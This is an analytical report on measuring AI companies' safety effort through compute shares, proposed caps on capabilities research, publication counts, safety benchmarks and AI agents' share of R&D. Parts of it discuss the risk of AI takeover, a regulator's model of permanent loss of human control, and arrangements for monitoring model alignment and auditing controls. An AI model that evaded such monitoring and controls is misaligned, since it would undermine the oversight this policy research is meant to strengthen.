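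The change moves 45 percentage points away from capabilities R&D. Customers receive 32 of them, and safeguard classifiers and non-capabilities R&D gain about 7 each. Compute for non-capabilities R&D nearly triples, but its share of R&D compute rises about sixfold, from 6% to 37%, partly because total R&D compute shrinks.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors) by a year. They think a year most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use it to set up stronger rules. They published quickly because they consider the problem urgent, and they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

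### Why non-capabilities R&D is not safety effort

Lifland's first description of the scheme lists "safety R&D" as a category, while Larsen and Dean use "non-capabilities R&D". These two categories could differ considerably.

Like Anthropic, Larsen and Dean count mixed-purpose work as capabilities work. Their main examples include generating or filtering training data. Read literally, that would cover a team that removes instructions for making weapons from the data, even though its purpose is to prevent harm. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give, but they think the exact wording matters little as long as companies can't use the non-capabilities category to make large gains in capabilities.

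Westover and Sheffield try to supply the definition. Their main test is whether a large cut in the compute for "capabilities activities" would substantially slow AI progress. They say their definition is an imperfect guide to whether a given activity will improve capabilities, because the boundaries are too fuzzy.

Larsen and Dean exempt "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". The second exemption makes sense for a cap, since product work that doesn't lead to stronger models does little to speed up AI progress. But it means the non-capabilities total can include work with no safety purpose. If product development used one of the four percentage points in their example, only 3% of compute would be left for safety research.

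The figure for non-capabilities R&D omits mixed-purpose work and may include ordinary product work, so it is neither a minimum nor a maximum for safety compute. A separate line for product development would easily keep product work out. Westover and Sheffield also suggest dropping one or both exemptions if auditors find them too hard to apply. Without the exemption for narrow safety activities, safety research would be counted in the capabilities total.

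Another of their principles, which matters even more for measuring effort, is to treat activities that use little compute as negligible, because misclassifying them would barely change the total. That is sensible when enforcing a cap, but a lot of safety work uses little compute. Twenty researchers who each kept eight H100s busy all year would use 160 chips, or 0.016% of compute at a company with the equivalent of a million H100s. That would round to zero in the published report. The work of a policy team or of people planning for emergencies would hardly appear even in the log.

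### Misclassification and compute outside the company

Larsen and Dean don't think their basic method could verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies strong reasons to find loopholes. They worry most that a company could classify capabilities work as something else or use compute outside the company. They recommend that each report state explicitly that the company does neither. A determined company could still cheat, but it would have to make a false statement rather than a vague omission.

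Executives could also lie, or staff could conspire without their knowledge. Even without deliberate deception, a researcher whose project could fit two categories may choose the one that helps the company stay under its cap, and the misreporting from hundreds of such choices would add up.

Larsen and Dean expect an error of about 6% even with strong auditing, and an error that size could weaken a 15% cap. If the error is six percentage points of all compute, a company reporting 15% could be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows. If it is 6% of the reported figure, the company could be using at most about 16%.

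Auditors checking a cap on capabilities work would have little reason to look for safety work that a company had classified as capabilities by mistake. They would look mainly for capabilities work classified as safety, and Westover and Sheffield's preference for counting doubtful work as capabilities would further lower the safety figure. Even an accurate audit would probably understate safety research, except where product development made up the difference.

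Companies may object that the reports would help their rivals. Percentages alone are less sensitive than amounts because they don't reveal the size of a company's fleet. But a fortnightly series could reveal the start of a large training run if the capabilities share jumped. Publishing the figures a few months late would reduce that risk, and auditors could still see them immediately.

### Why a unit of compute changes in value

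Converting a mixed fleet into H100-equivalents requires a ratio for each type of chip:

H100-equivalent hours = sum of (hours on each type of chip × that chip's ratio to an H100)

The simplest ratio compares how many arithmetic operations the chips can perform per second. But a chip running a trained model also has to fetch data from memory and exchange data with other chips, so *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) also includes memory and communication between chips.

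The ratio used to convert hours on one chip into hours on another can change a percentage as well as an amount. Suppose a safety team uses 40,000 hours on H100s while the rest of the company uses 200,000 hours on a newer chip, which does arithmetic four times as fast as an H100 but moves data only twice as fast. The safety team's share of the company's compute is about 5% if the hours are converted by arithmetic speed and about 9% if they are converted by the speed of moving data.

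| Basis for the ratio | Safety | Everything else | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed | 40,000 | 800,000 | 4.8% |
| Speed of moving data | 40,000 | 400,000 | 9.1% |

Either ratio could be reasonable, depending on the work the chips do. Publishing the conversion ratios, as Larsen and Dean propose, would help, but readers would also need the hours for each chip type, broken down by category, to redo the calculation. If safety and capabilities teams used the same mix of chips for similar work, the choice of ratio wouldn't affect the split between them.

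#### Better algorithms

An H100-hour also achieves more each year because researchers find more efficient ways to train and run models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a company could match this year's results next year with a sixth of the compute.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms have contributed more than any other factor to recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and he said public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high. Judging those models by their training compute would have underestimated how much Anthropic's methods had improved. Kaplan still described compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

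Efficiency gains are one reason Lifland wants to limit research compute as well as large training runs. If a company delayed its training runs but kept improving its algorithms, it would build up unused software progress, and models could improve suddenly when training resumed. A cap on R&D compute also slows the experiments that produce better algorithms.

Safety researchers may benefit less from these gains than capabilities researchers do. A team that tests the newest model has to run that model, however large it is, so being able to train last year's model for a sixth of the cost helps little.

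#### What a share avoids

Total computing capacity from AI chips has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Suppose a company's fleet grows at that rate and it gives safety research a fixed number of H100-equivalent hours, which start out as 4% of its compute. Those hours would be 1.2% of its compute after one year and about 0.4% after two. If safety research became six times as efficient each year, the same hours would achieve 36 times as much after two years. Safety research would look neglected as a share of the company's compute, even while it appeared to be making rapid progress on the problem.

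A share avoids several of these difficulties. It doesn't depend on whether the basic unit is an H100 or some other chip, and it doesn't go out of date when the fleet grows. Efficiency gains also cancel out if they help all kinds of work equally.

A steady share of R&D compute for safety can hide a shift towards capabilities. If safety research became twice as efficient in a year while the other 94% of R&D compute became six times as efficient, safety would still use 6% of the compute but would account for only about 2% of the work done, measured by the compute that work would have needed a year earlier.

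Growth also weakens a cap set as a share of compute. If a company's compute grew 3.3-fold in a year, 15% of it would then equal about half of the company's total today. A company that had been using 64% of its compute for capabilities would be using the same amount again after about 15 months under the cap, with better algorithms. This simple calculation roughly agrees with Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year's delay.

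### Minimum shares for safety

A cap on compute for capabilities research doesn't guarantee that safety research will get the freed chips. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* therefore proposes minimums for other uses. Companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for capabilities.

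The group would begin with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little damage even if companies effectively used all of it for capabilities. It would then adjust the rules until they produced useful safety work, and only after that raise the minimum to something like 25%. For a pilot, the group suggests 5% to 20%. The starting level is barely above the 4% for non-capabilities R&D in Larsen and Dean's example, so a company like that one would have to change very little. Unlike OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of the compute it had secured, the minimum would grow with the company.

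#### Publication instead of classification

Requiring a minimum share of compute for safety research gives companies an incentive to label capabilities work as safety research, and the AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could tell the two apart. It proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results produced with this compute, with limited exceptions. A company that used the compute for capabilities research would then pay the full cost and share the benefits with all its competitors. Auditors would mostly check that the company had published the work. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

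The rule could make the research less useful, because a company might keep its best models and algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them. The group would let researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold sensitive details, as long as any progress in capabilities still became public. The group also considers keeping the work private and having auditors confirm that it is safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using the insights in frontier models.

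Requiring publication would also make the figure measure openness as well as effort. A company with a large confidential programme for testing dangerous capabilities could report little qualifying compute, while one that published routine experiments could easily reach the minimum.

Even published safety research can help capabilities. In its projections, the group assumes that the 25% of compute allocated to safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% allocated to capabilities R&D. Total capabilities effort would then be equivalent to 10% of compute, double the official 5%.

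#### Arguments over fixed shares

The AI Futures Project makes a strong argument against its own proposal. A constant limit on AI R&D gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, but that time would be more useful later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can contribute more to safety research. The group would prefer a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month, if competent assessors could apply it. A company could then move faster when it had good evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose safer methods even if they were less efficient.

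Regulators could introduce a share sooner than a risk limit. A share also relies less on assessors' judgement and would be harder for a government to use against a company it disliked. An early slowdown may also be useful if foreign rivals are stealing models or learning from their outputs.

Another common objection is that American limits would let China take the lead. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, so it sees room for a temporary slowdown. It also argues that China gains less from theft when there are fewer advanced models to steal. But the one-year estimate is uncertain, and a slowdown based on it could end abruptly if the estimate proved too high.

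No minimum of this kind is in force. Gan points out that six AI and chip companies agreed in September 2026 to monitor their models' alignment and have independent auditors assess their controls. The agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, doesn't set any amount or share of compute for safety research.

### Where extra safety compute could come from

A minimum share would also require taking chips from other uses. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares taking them from customers with taking them from capabilities research. His model covers one company over an 18-month period, from when AI can fully automate coding to when it outperforms top experts at nearly every cognitive task.

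At the start, capabilities research has 50% of the compute, safety 5% and customers 45%. The company's total compute doubles every six months. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces all later risk, and half of the initial learning would happen even without compute set aside for it. The other half has diminishing returns:

rate of safety learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

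The rate is 1 at the initial share of 5%. Increasing the share to 10% raises the rate by about 20%, and increasing it to 14.8% raises the rate by 36%.

A regulator tries to minimise the chance of a catastrophe, which Gan defines as a permanent loss of human control over AI. It can't delay any stage of AI development by more than 12 months, or reduce the value of customer services during the period by more than 11.5%. Gan assumes that this value rises with the square root of customers' compute. Cutting customers' share of compute from 45% to 35.2% therefore reduces the value by 1 − √(35.2 ÷ 45), or about 11.5%, which is the most allowed. The freed compute raises safety's share to 14.8%.

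| Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| More than a third at first, falling to 5% by the midpoint of capability development | 51% |

When Gan starts with a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the early-heavy plan cuts it to 14%. Spending early works better because what the company learns protects against more of the risk still to come. Customers also give up less, since the company has fewer chips and weaker models then. A critic who saw the company's safety share fall from over a third to 5% might reasonably suspect neglect, even though the early-heavy plan was the best customer-funded plan Gan tested.

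#### Customers or capabilities research

Taking chips from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also delays better models for customers. Halving the research share would postpone the end of the period by about four months. In Gan's main case, where customers can use all the research compute freed at the end, they should fund the extra safety work.

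The answer reverses if research takes more than about 64% of compute, because each percentage point taken from research then causes less delay. Larsen and Dean's invented company is almost exactly at that threshold. Gan reads Anthropic's accounts as showing that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers, and he concludes that Anthropic should take the extra compute from capabilities research. But the 73% also includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below the threshold.

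Gan's main case conflicts with the AI Futures Project's plan, which would give customers more compute. They differ mostly because the AI Futures Project wants to delay advanced AI, whereas Gan treats delay as a harm to customers and limits it.

#### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's probabilities depend on untested assumptions. The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, which also guessed that careful regulation could reduce the risk to 40%. Gan treats that 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to work out how productive safety research is. Gan therefore assumes that safety research can greatly reduce the risk, so the fall from 75% to 51% can't be evidence that it does.

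Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the 18-month period. In one variant where the danger continues afterwards, a fixed allocation with the same limit on lost services leaves the chance of catastrophe above 99%. Gan acknowledges other limitations, such as modelling only one company and leaving out its rivals' responses.

He tested how much a regulator would lose by choosing fixed shares before knowing how safety research works. When customers could use all the compute freed at the end, knowing whether safety work also advanced capabilities could reduce the worst-case loss by 5.9 percentage points of catastrophe risk, while knowing whether safety research was unusually unproductive didn't reduce it. This gives auditors another reason to record mixed-purpose work separately, because a regulator choosing a minimum share would need to know how much of it there is.

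## Counting publications: how much company research is about safety

Anyone can count the papers and posts on a company's website, while auditors need access to its records to check how it uses compute. Publications are also the only output measure in common use.

### Trends at three companies

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) estimated safety's share of publications at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The data were 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications index, which begins in 2023. Finke gave the titles to Gemini-Flash-3, a Google language model, and asked how likely each was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. A publication counted as safety research if its safety probability rounded up to one. Finke then fitted a line of joined straight segments for each company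 to show how the chance that a publication was about safety changed over time.

Anthropic's safety share fell, OpenAI's rose, and DeepMind's rose slightly. The fall at Anthropic surprised Finke most, because people who work on AI safety generally believe that Anthropic puts a larger share of its resources into safety than other companies do. Finke concluded that this reputation comes mostly from the company's work around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

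The samples are small. OpenAI published about six of these posts a year, so reclassifying one post would change a typical year's share by about 17 percentage points. Finke also notes that the confidence intervals for the three companies overlap or nearly overlap, so the data can't support a firm ranking.

Rounding also hides mixed-purpose work. Ten titles that each had a 40% chance of being about safety would add nothing to the safety total, while ten at 60% would add ten.

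Finke mainly cautions that blog posts and indexed papers are different units. A company chooses a few results to feature on its website, whereas an index also lists routine papers. OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for its posts than Anthropic does. Finke therefore advises readers to give less weight to the gap between DeepMind and the other two companies, and thinks DeepMind's figure is probably closer to the true share of researchers' time spent on safety.

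One reader disagreed about DeepMind, which publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its Gemini models. If 15 of every 100 DeepMind papers were about safety and 50 were about other sciences, excluding those 50 would raise the safety share from 15% to 30%.

### Why Anthropic's share could fall without less safety work

Finke suggests that Anthropic's safety research may have held steady while the people working on products such as Claude Code published more. Suppose a company runs 100 research projects a year, ten of them on safety. It publishes most of its safety work and, at first, very little of the rest.

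| | Safety projects published | Other projects published | Safety share of publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 47% |
| Second year | 8 of 10 | 27 of 90 | 23% |

The published share halves, although safety makes up 10% of the company's projects in both years.

Finke's program also missed some of Anthropic's safety work. A reader pointed out that many of the company's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, and Finke agreed to include that blog in a second version. If the program had found 8 safety posts among 20 and missed 15 on the alignment blog, the correct share would be 66% instead of 40%. A gradual move of safety posts to that blog could also make the measured share fall even if the actual share did not.

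The analysis is good evidence that Anthropic's main research page has become less focused on safety, but much weaker evidence that the company's researchers have.

### Two earlier studies

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), researchers at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), had already looked at the same three companies. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, they collected papers published between January 2022 and July 2024 about developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked for the company.

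The team went through the companies' websites by hand. They also searched paper titles on arXiv, a server where researchers post work before peer review, and checked the results themselves. They then put each paper under the one topic that fitted best and used a language model to check their choices.

| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% |
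| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 11% |
| Five other topics | 11 | 14% |
| Total | 80 | |

They found no papers on two further topics: risks from AI systems interacting with each other, and ways to limit the harm a misaligned model could do.

Delaney and colleagues counted only safety papers, so their study can't give safety's share of company research. Their total also depends heavily on mixed-purpose work. Training with human feedback began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots more helpful, and leaving that topic out would cut the total from 80 papers to 49.

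Even a careful count can contain large errors. IAPS says the first version of the study covered 61 papers because a fault in the code had excluded some that qualified. Fixing it raised the total by almost a third. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a LessWrong post about the study, Arthur Conmy described scanning the corrected data for a familiar research area and assuming that the whole dataset was "fairly noisy".

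The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, has estimated safety's share of AI research worldwide. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* covered 2017 to 2022, and *Still a drop in the bucket* updated the figures a year later.

| Period | Safety articles | Share of all AI research | Citations per safety article | Citations per AI article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
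| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 2% | 33 | 16 |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% | 28 | 16 |

The annual number of safety articles roughly quadrupled in each period, but safety's share hardly changed because AI research as a whole was growing too. ETO's country figures for 2019 to 2024 imply a total of around 56,000 safety articles.

ETO defines safety research as work focused on making AI systems do what they are meant to do, with minimal harmful side effects, in real-world conditions. The definition covers research on bias, explainability and the robustness of any AI system, but it leaves out most privacy research and makes public policy papers less likely to qualify. Analysts labelled sample articles by hand, and ETO used those labels to develop a classifier for English-language articles. ETO calls the results estimates and says the definition is deliberately broad.

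Robert Bosch, a German engineering company, ranks eighth among companies in ETO's data, with 93 safety articles from 2019 to 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't in the top ten. Bosch probably ranks so high because the definition covers the reliability of ordinary industrial AI, and because ETO's database contains scholarly articles rather than company blog posts. The 2% figure is therefore a poor measure of how much work goes into controlling the most advanced models.

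### Research that outsiders never see

Finke assumed that companies would publish their successful research after a delay of about six months. A reader replied that the leading developers rarely share anything that would help improve frontier models' capabilities, though many still publish commercially useful safety work. If so, counting publications will usually overstate the share of company research that is about safety. In the example above, safety was 10% of the company's projects but 47% of its publications in the first year.

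Companies also hold back safety research. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons:

- Some safety methods also make models more capable, so publishing them could help competitors.
- Foreign governments could use the results, which may raise national security concerns.
- People trying to misuse a model could learn how to defeat its protections.
- Writing a paper takes time that researchers may prefer to spend on something else.

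These reasons apply more strongly to some topics than others. Delaney and colleagues expect publishing interpretability research to cause few problems, but they think companies should keep some research on hostile inputs private. Interpretability had almost twice as many papers as robustness in their sample, but the difference in actual work could be much smaller.

Permission to publish can vary between companies too. Safety researchers Finke knows at DeepMind seemed to have more trouble getting resources or permission. This is second-hand evidence from an unknown number of people, but it fits Kokotajlo's description of a "chilling effect" at OpenAI. If a company started blocking half of its safety papers, its published safety output would halve even though its researchers were doing the same work.

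A lot of safety work would never become a paper, even under a generous publication policy. Engineers who maintain a safeguard classifier, or staff who review an AI agent's suspicious actions, may have nothing new to report. The news site Semafor noted in its coverage of the ETO study that not all safety research appears in public papers.

Delaney and colleagues try to correct for hidden research by asking what each company has an incentive to study. They consider whether work on a topic would protect the company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. This can suggest which topics are likely to have unpublished work, but not how much there is.

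### How AI-assisted writing inflates counts

arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, compared with 20,569 in September 2024 and 9,869 in September 2016, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Submissions grew by about 10% a year between 2016 and 2024, then by about 40% a year. If the earlier rate had continued, September 2026 would have brought about 24,700 submissions, so roughly 15,700 of the actual total came from faster growth.

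Boboris attributes part of the increase to AI tools that make some research tasks faster and easier, so some of the extra papers report real work. But Gault (2026) quotes arXiv's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope" and about researchers who divide one study into several articles. arXiv's staff have also seen a large increase in dense papers written by AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors submit a large number of low-quality papers.

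The rise has been steepest in AI. Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's response, writes that submissions to the site's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years. Gault gives a sixfold increase for all of computer science, which is less plausible because total submissions only doubled.

Suppose an AI category on arXiv grew sixfold while arXiv as a whole doubled, and safety papers kept a constant share of the category. The number of safety papers would grow sixfold, and their share of arXiv would triple. Neither increase would show that people had become more interested in safety.

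Splitting studies has a similar effect on a single company. If a company publishes 20 safety papers and 80 others, its safety share is 20%. If its safety researchers divide every study into two papers, the share rises to 40 out of 120, or 33%. With AI tools, writing the extra papers takes little effort.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month and three active submissions. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the policy, but the cap didn't bring submissions back to their 2024 level.

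The cap would do little to stop a company from inflating its output. Avasthi points out that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns. Fifty researchers could submit 100 papers a month between them. The cap also doesn't affect posts on a company's own website, and such posts made up all of Finke's data for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Avasthi also objects that the cap hurts honest researchers, such as a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work. If the cap delays some papers until the next month, monthly counts will partly reflect arXiv's rules. Anyone tracking safety papers through 2026 would have to account for both the surge in submissions and the cap.

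### Weighting papers by quality

A minor result and a major discovery each count as one paper. People who study research output usually try to correct for this with citations, expert ratings or the standing of the journal or conference.

#### Citations

Citations distinguish some groups that publish similar numbers of papers. ETO's data for 2019 to 2024 include 2,471 safety articles with British authors and 2,327 with Indian authors, but 313 highly cited articles with British authors and 100 with Indian authors. The gap could reflect better research, better-known universities or earlier publication. The number of Indian articles has grown very quickly, and new papers have had less time to attract citations.

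ETO defines highly cited articles as the top 10% from each publication year, which reduces the advantage older articles have. Even so, the organisation with the most highly cited safety articles changed with each release: Google in the 2017–2022 data, Carnegie Mellon University in 2018–2023 and Tsinghua University in 2019–2024. Consecutive periods share five of their six years, so the quality of research is unlikely to have changed that much.

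The ranking also depends on whether we count articles or citations. In the latest data, Tsinghua has 145 highly cited articles and Carnegie Mellon has 126, but Carnegie Mellon's have more than twice as many citations per article. Adding up these articles' citations would put Carnegie Mellon ahead by about two to one.

Safety's share of AI research also depends on whether one counts articles or citations. Safety accounts for about 2% of articles but roughly 3.5% of citations, because the average safety article has 28 citations and the average AI article has 16. Neither percentage measures the work that went into the articles.

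Citation counts can undercount company research because many databases don't track citations to blog posts, and nobody outside the company can cite a confidential report. A company that published its best safety work informally would score badly.

#### Expert ratings

Experts could read each publication and judge how much it contributed, but none of the three studies did this. Two experts who each spent an hour on every one of Finke's 378 publications would need a combined 19 working weeks or so, which a government or a large foundation could afford. Rating ETO's 45,000 articles the same way would take more than 40 years of full-time work.

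Experts may also disagree about a paper's value, which is harder to judge than its topic. ETO's analysts needed several rounds of labelling just to refine a definition of safety research. Reputation could also influence the experts, although hiding the authors' names would help.

Finke regards the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index as a much better version of the publication analysis. Its grades cover a company's safety practices as a whole, so they can reflect work that never becomes a paper, but they don't measure how much effort the company puts into safety.

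#### Venue and number of authors

Counting only papers from selective conferences and journals would exclude most thin or automatically generated ones. It would also exclude company blog posts without a corresponding accepted paper, and delay the count until reviewers decided.

When a venue changes its rules, publication counts from before and after the change can be hard to compare. Gault reports that in late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science, citing low-effort work written with AI. Avasthi describes the change as requiring peer review before such papers can appear. Either way, a count based on arXiv would have lost some papers that argue for a particular approach to safety, even if researchers had written just as many.

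Finke suggests giving more weight to publications with more authors, as a rough estimate of the effort behind them. This would help distinguish a large project from a short note, but author lists don't show how much time each person spent. Twenty people who each spent 5% of a year on a paper supplied one FTE, the same as two people who each spent half a year on another paper. Weighting by number of authors would make the first paper count ten times as much.

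### Testing models instead of counting papers

If safety research aims to make models safer, an alternative to counting papers is to test the models. Developers usually do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's general ability.

They first took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, medicine and reasoning. They combined these into a single capability score for each model using principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores on which the models differ most. This score captured about 71% of the variation. They then calculated the correlation between the models' capability ranking and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two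 rankings match, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | shows little social bias | −0.37 |
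| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. Some correlated with it more strongly than capability benchmarks did with one another (about 0.68 on average). A company could therefore raise its TruthfulQA score by training a larger model, without doing any more safety research.

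Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when people present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. They blame corporate public relations, researchers who want safety grants, and a habit of treating anything from a well-known safety team as safety research. That habit also affects publication counts, since a paper may be counted as safety research because of who wrote it.

The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error on which lower is better, nevertheless gives them different results:

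- first model: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
- second model: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

The first model scores better only because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score, but 0.20 between accuracy and an error measure that isolates calibration.

A more capable model that makes fewer mistakes is safer in that respect, whatever caused the improvement, and this matters to the people who use it. But someone measuring safety effort wants to know what the company did beyond making its model more capable. Ren and colleagues also warn that the same gain in capability can increase the danger of misuse, as the results for biological weapons suggest.

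In a comment on adamk, Ren and colleagues' *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), a post about the paper, nostalgebraist objected that the paper refers to the "slope" between capability and safety scores as well as the correlation, but doesn't define slope in its methods section. If three models score 80.0, 80.1 and 80.2 in order of capability, the correlation is perfect, yet a company could hardly advertise a gain of 0.1. Correlation alone can therefore exaggerate how useful a benchmark would be for safetywashing.

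#### Later tests of safety benchmarks

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, models read records of agents' actions and decide which were unsafe. The models' ranking on R-Judge closely followed their general knowledge under one scoring rule, but hardly at all under another, which measured only how well they recognised safe records. Whether the test seemed to measure capability therefore depended on the scoring rule.

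R-Judge's main score also rewards a useless strategy. The score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would catch all of them and be right 52.7% of the time:

F1 = (2 × 1 × 0.527) ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored below that, although all five could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent.

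Three of the benchmarks rank the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, scored best on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and worst at recognising safe records on R-Judge. Its AgentHarm result may partly reflect limited ability, because the score doesn't distinguish a model that refuses a harmful task from one that tries and fails.

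Wang and colleagues think the benchmarks disagree because they test different behaviour, not because they are faulty. AgentHarm scores still had a correlation of 0.72 with a separate test of jailbreak resistance after adjusting for general knowledge. Benchmarks can apparently measure a specific kind of safety, such as refusing to help with harm, but those scores can't represent a company's whole safety effort.

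Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models differently. This could be because the tests are bad or because a word such as "bias" covers several distinct problems. The accuracy score on BBQ, which is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

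Even a perfect benchmark would not be a reliable measure of effort. A company could copy a rival's published safety method and get the same score for a fraction of the work. A more capable model can also be more dangerous despite better safeguards. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which might count as less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 can't produce anything as harmful as a weapon design. OpenAI almost certainly put far more work into GPT-5's safety than into GPT-2's.

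## When AI agents do the research

Headcount used to be a fair guide to how much research labour a company had. A safety team of 20 people may now have hundreds of AI agents working for it, but its headcount is still 20. Two teams of that size can now differ widely in research labour, depending on how many agents each can afford to run and how much of the work those agents can do.

Safety's share of staff can also mislead. Suppose 10 of a company's 100 researchers work on safety, and agents double the output of each safety researcher but quadruple that of everyone else. Safety is still 10% of the staff, but only 20 ÷ (20 + 360), or about 5%, of the work. Agents could plausibly help safety researchers less if they are most useful on tasks with a clear measure of success, which much safety research lacks.

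### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Its R&D Automation Index is meant to measure that share. IT之家 reports that Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once on a single internal platform.

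The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works entirely alone. At level 4, the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5, but over 90% of it involved at least close collaboration with Claude.

To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

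The 26% depends heavily on where that model set the boundary between two levels. It placed about 64% of the work between collaboration and AI leadership, so if it had rated a tenth of that work one level too low, the correct figure would be about 32%. Written records may also miss some work, such as a conversation about which experiment to run next.

Even an exact figure wouldn't let readers adjust a safety headcount. The index covers all AI R&D, and safety researchers may use Claude more or less than their colleagues do. Also, Claude leading 26% of the work doesn't mean it replaces 26% of the staff, because people do more of a task once it becomes easier.

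Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, and human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If AI made 80% of an engineer's work ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would take 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, making the engineer about 3.6 times as fast. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, guesses that the real gain is below twofold even when AI writes 90% of the code, because people use AI to write a lot of low-value code.

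### A second labour bill at OpenAI

OpenAI has published what its researchers' AI use would cost a customer. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000 (*Research acceleration*, September 2026). In November, OpenAI reported that the median had reached $2,400 a day (*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*).

A cost of $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. That is more than the $500,000 a company might pay to employ the researcher. A headcount doesn't include any of this cost, and a developer that runs its own models records it in its accounts as compute rather than pay.

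The yearly sum goes out of date quickly. The investor Tunguz gives a median of $14 a day for late March, and IT之家's *一天烧7000美元！OpenAI研究员疯狂用AI写代码* (2026) gives $162 for July.

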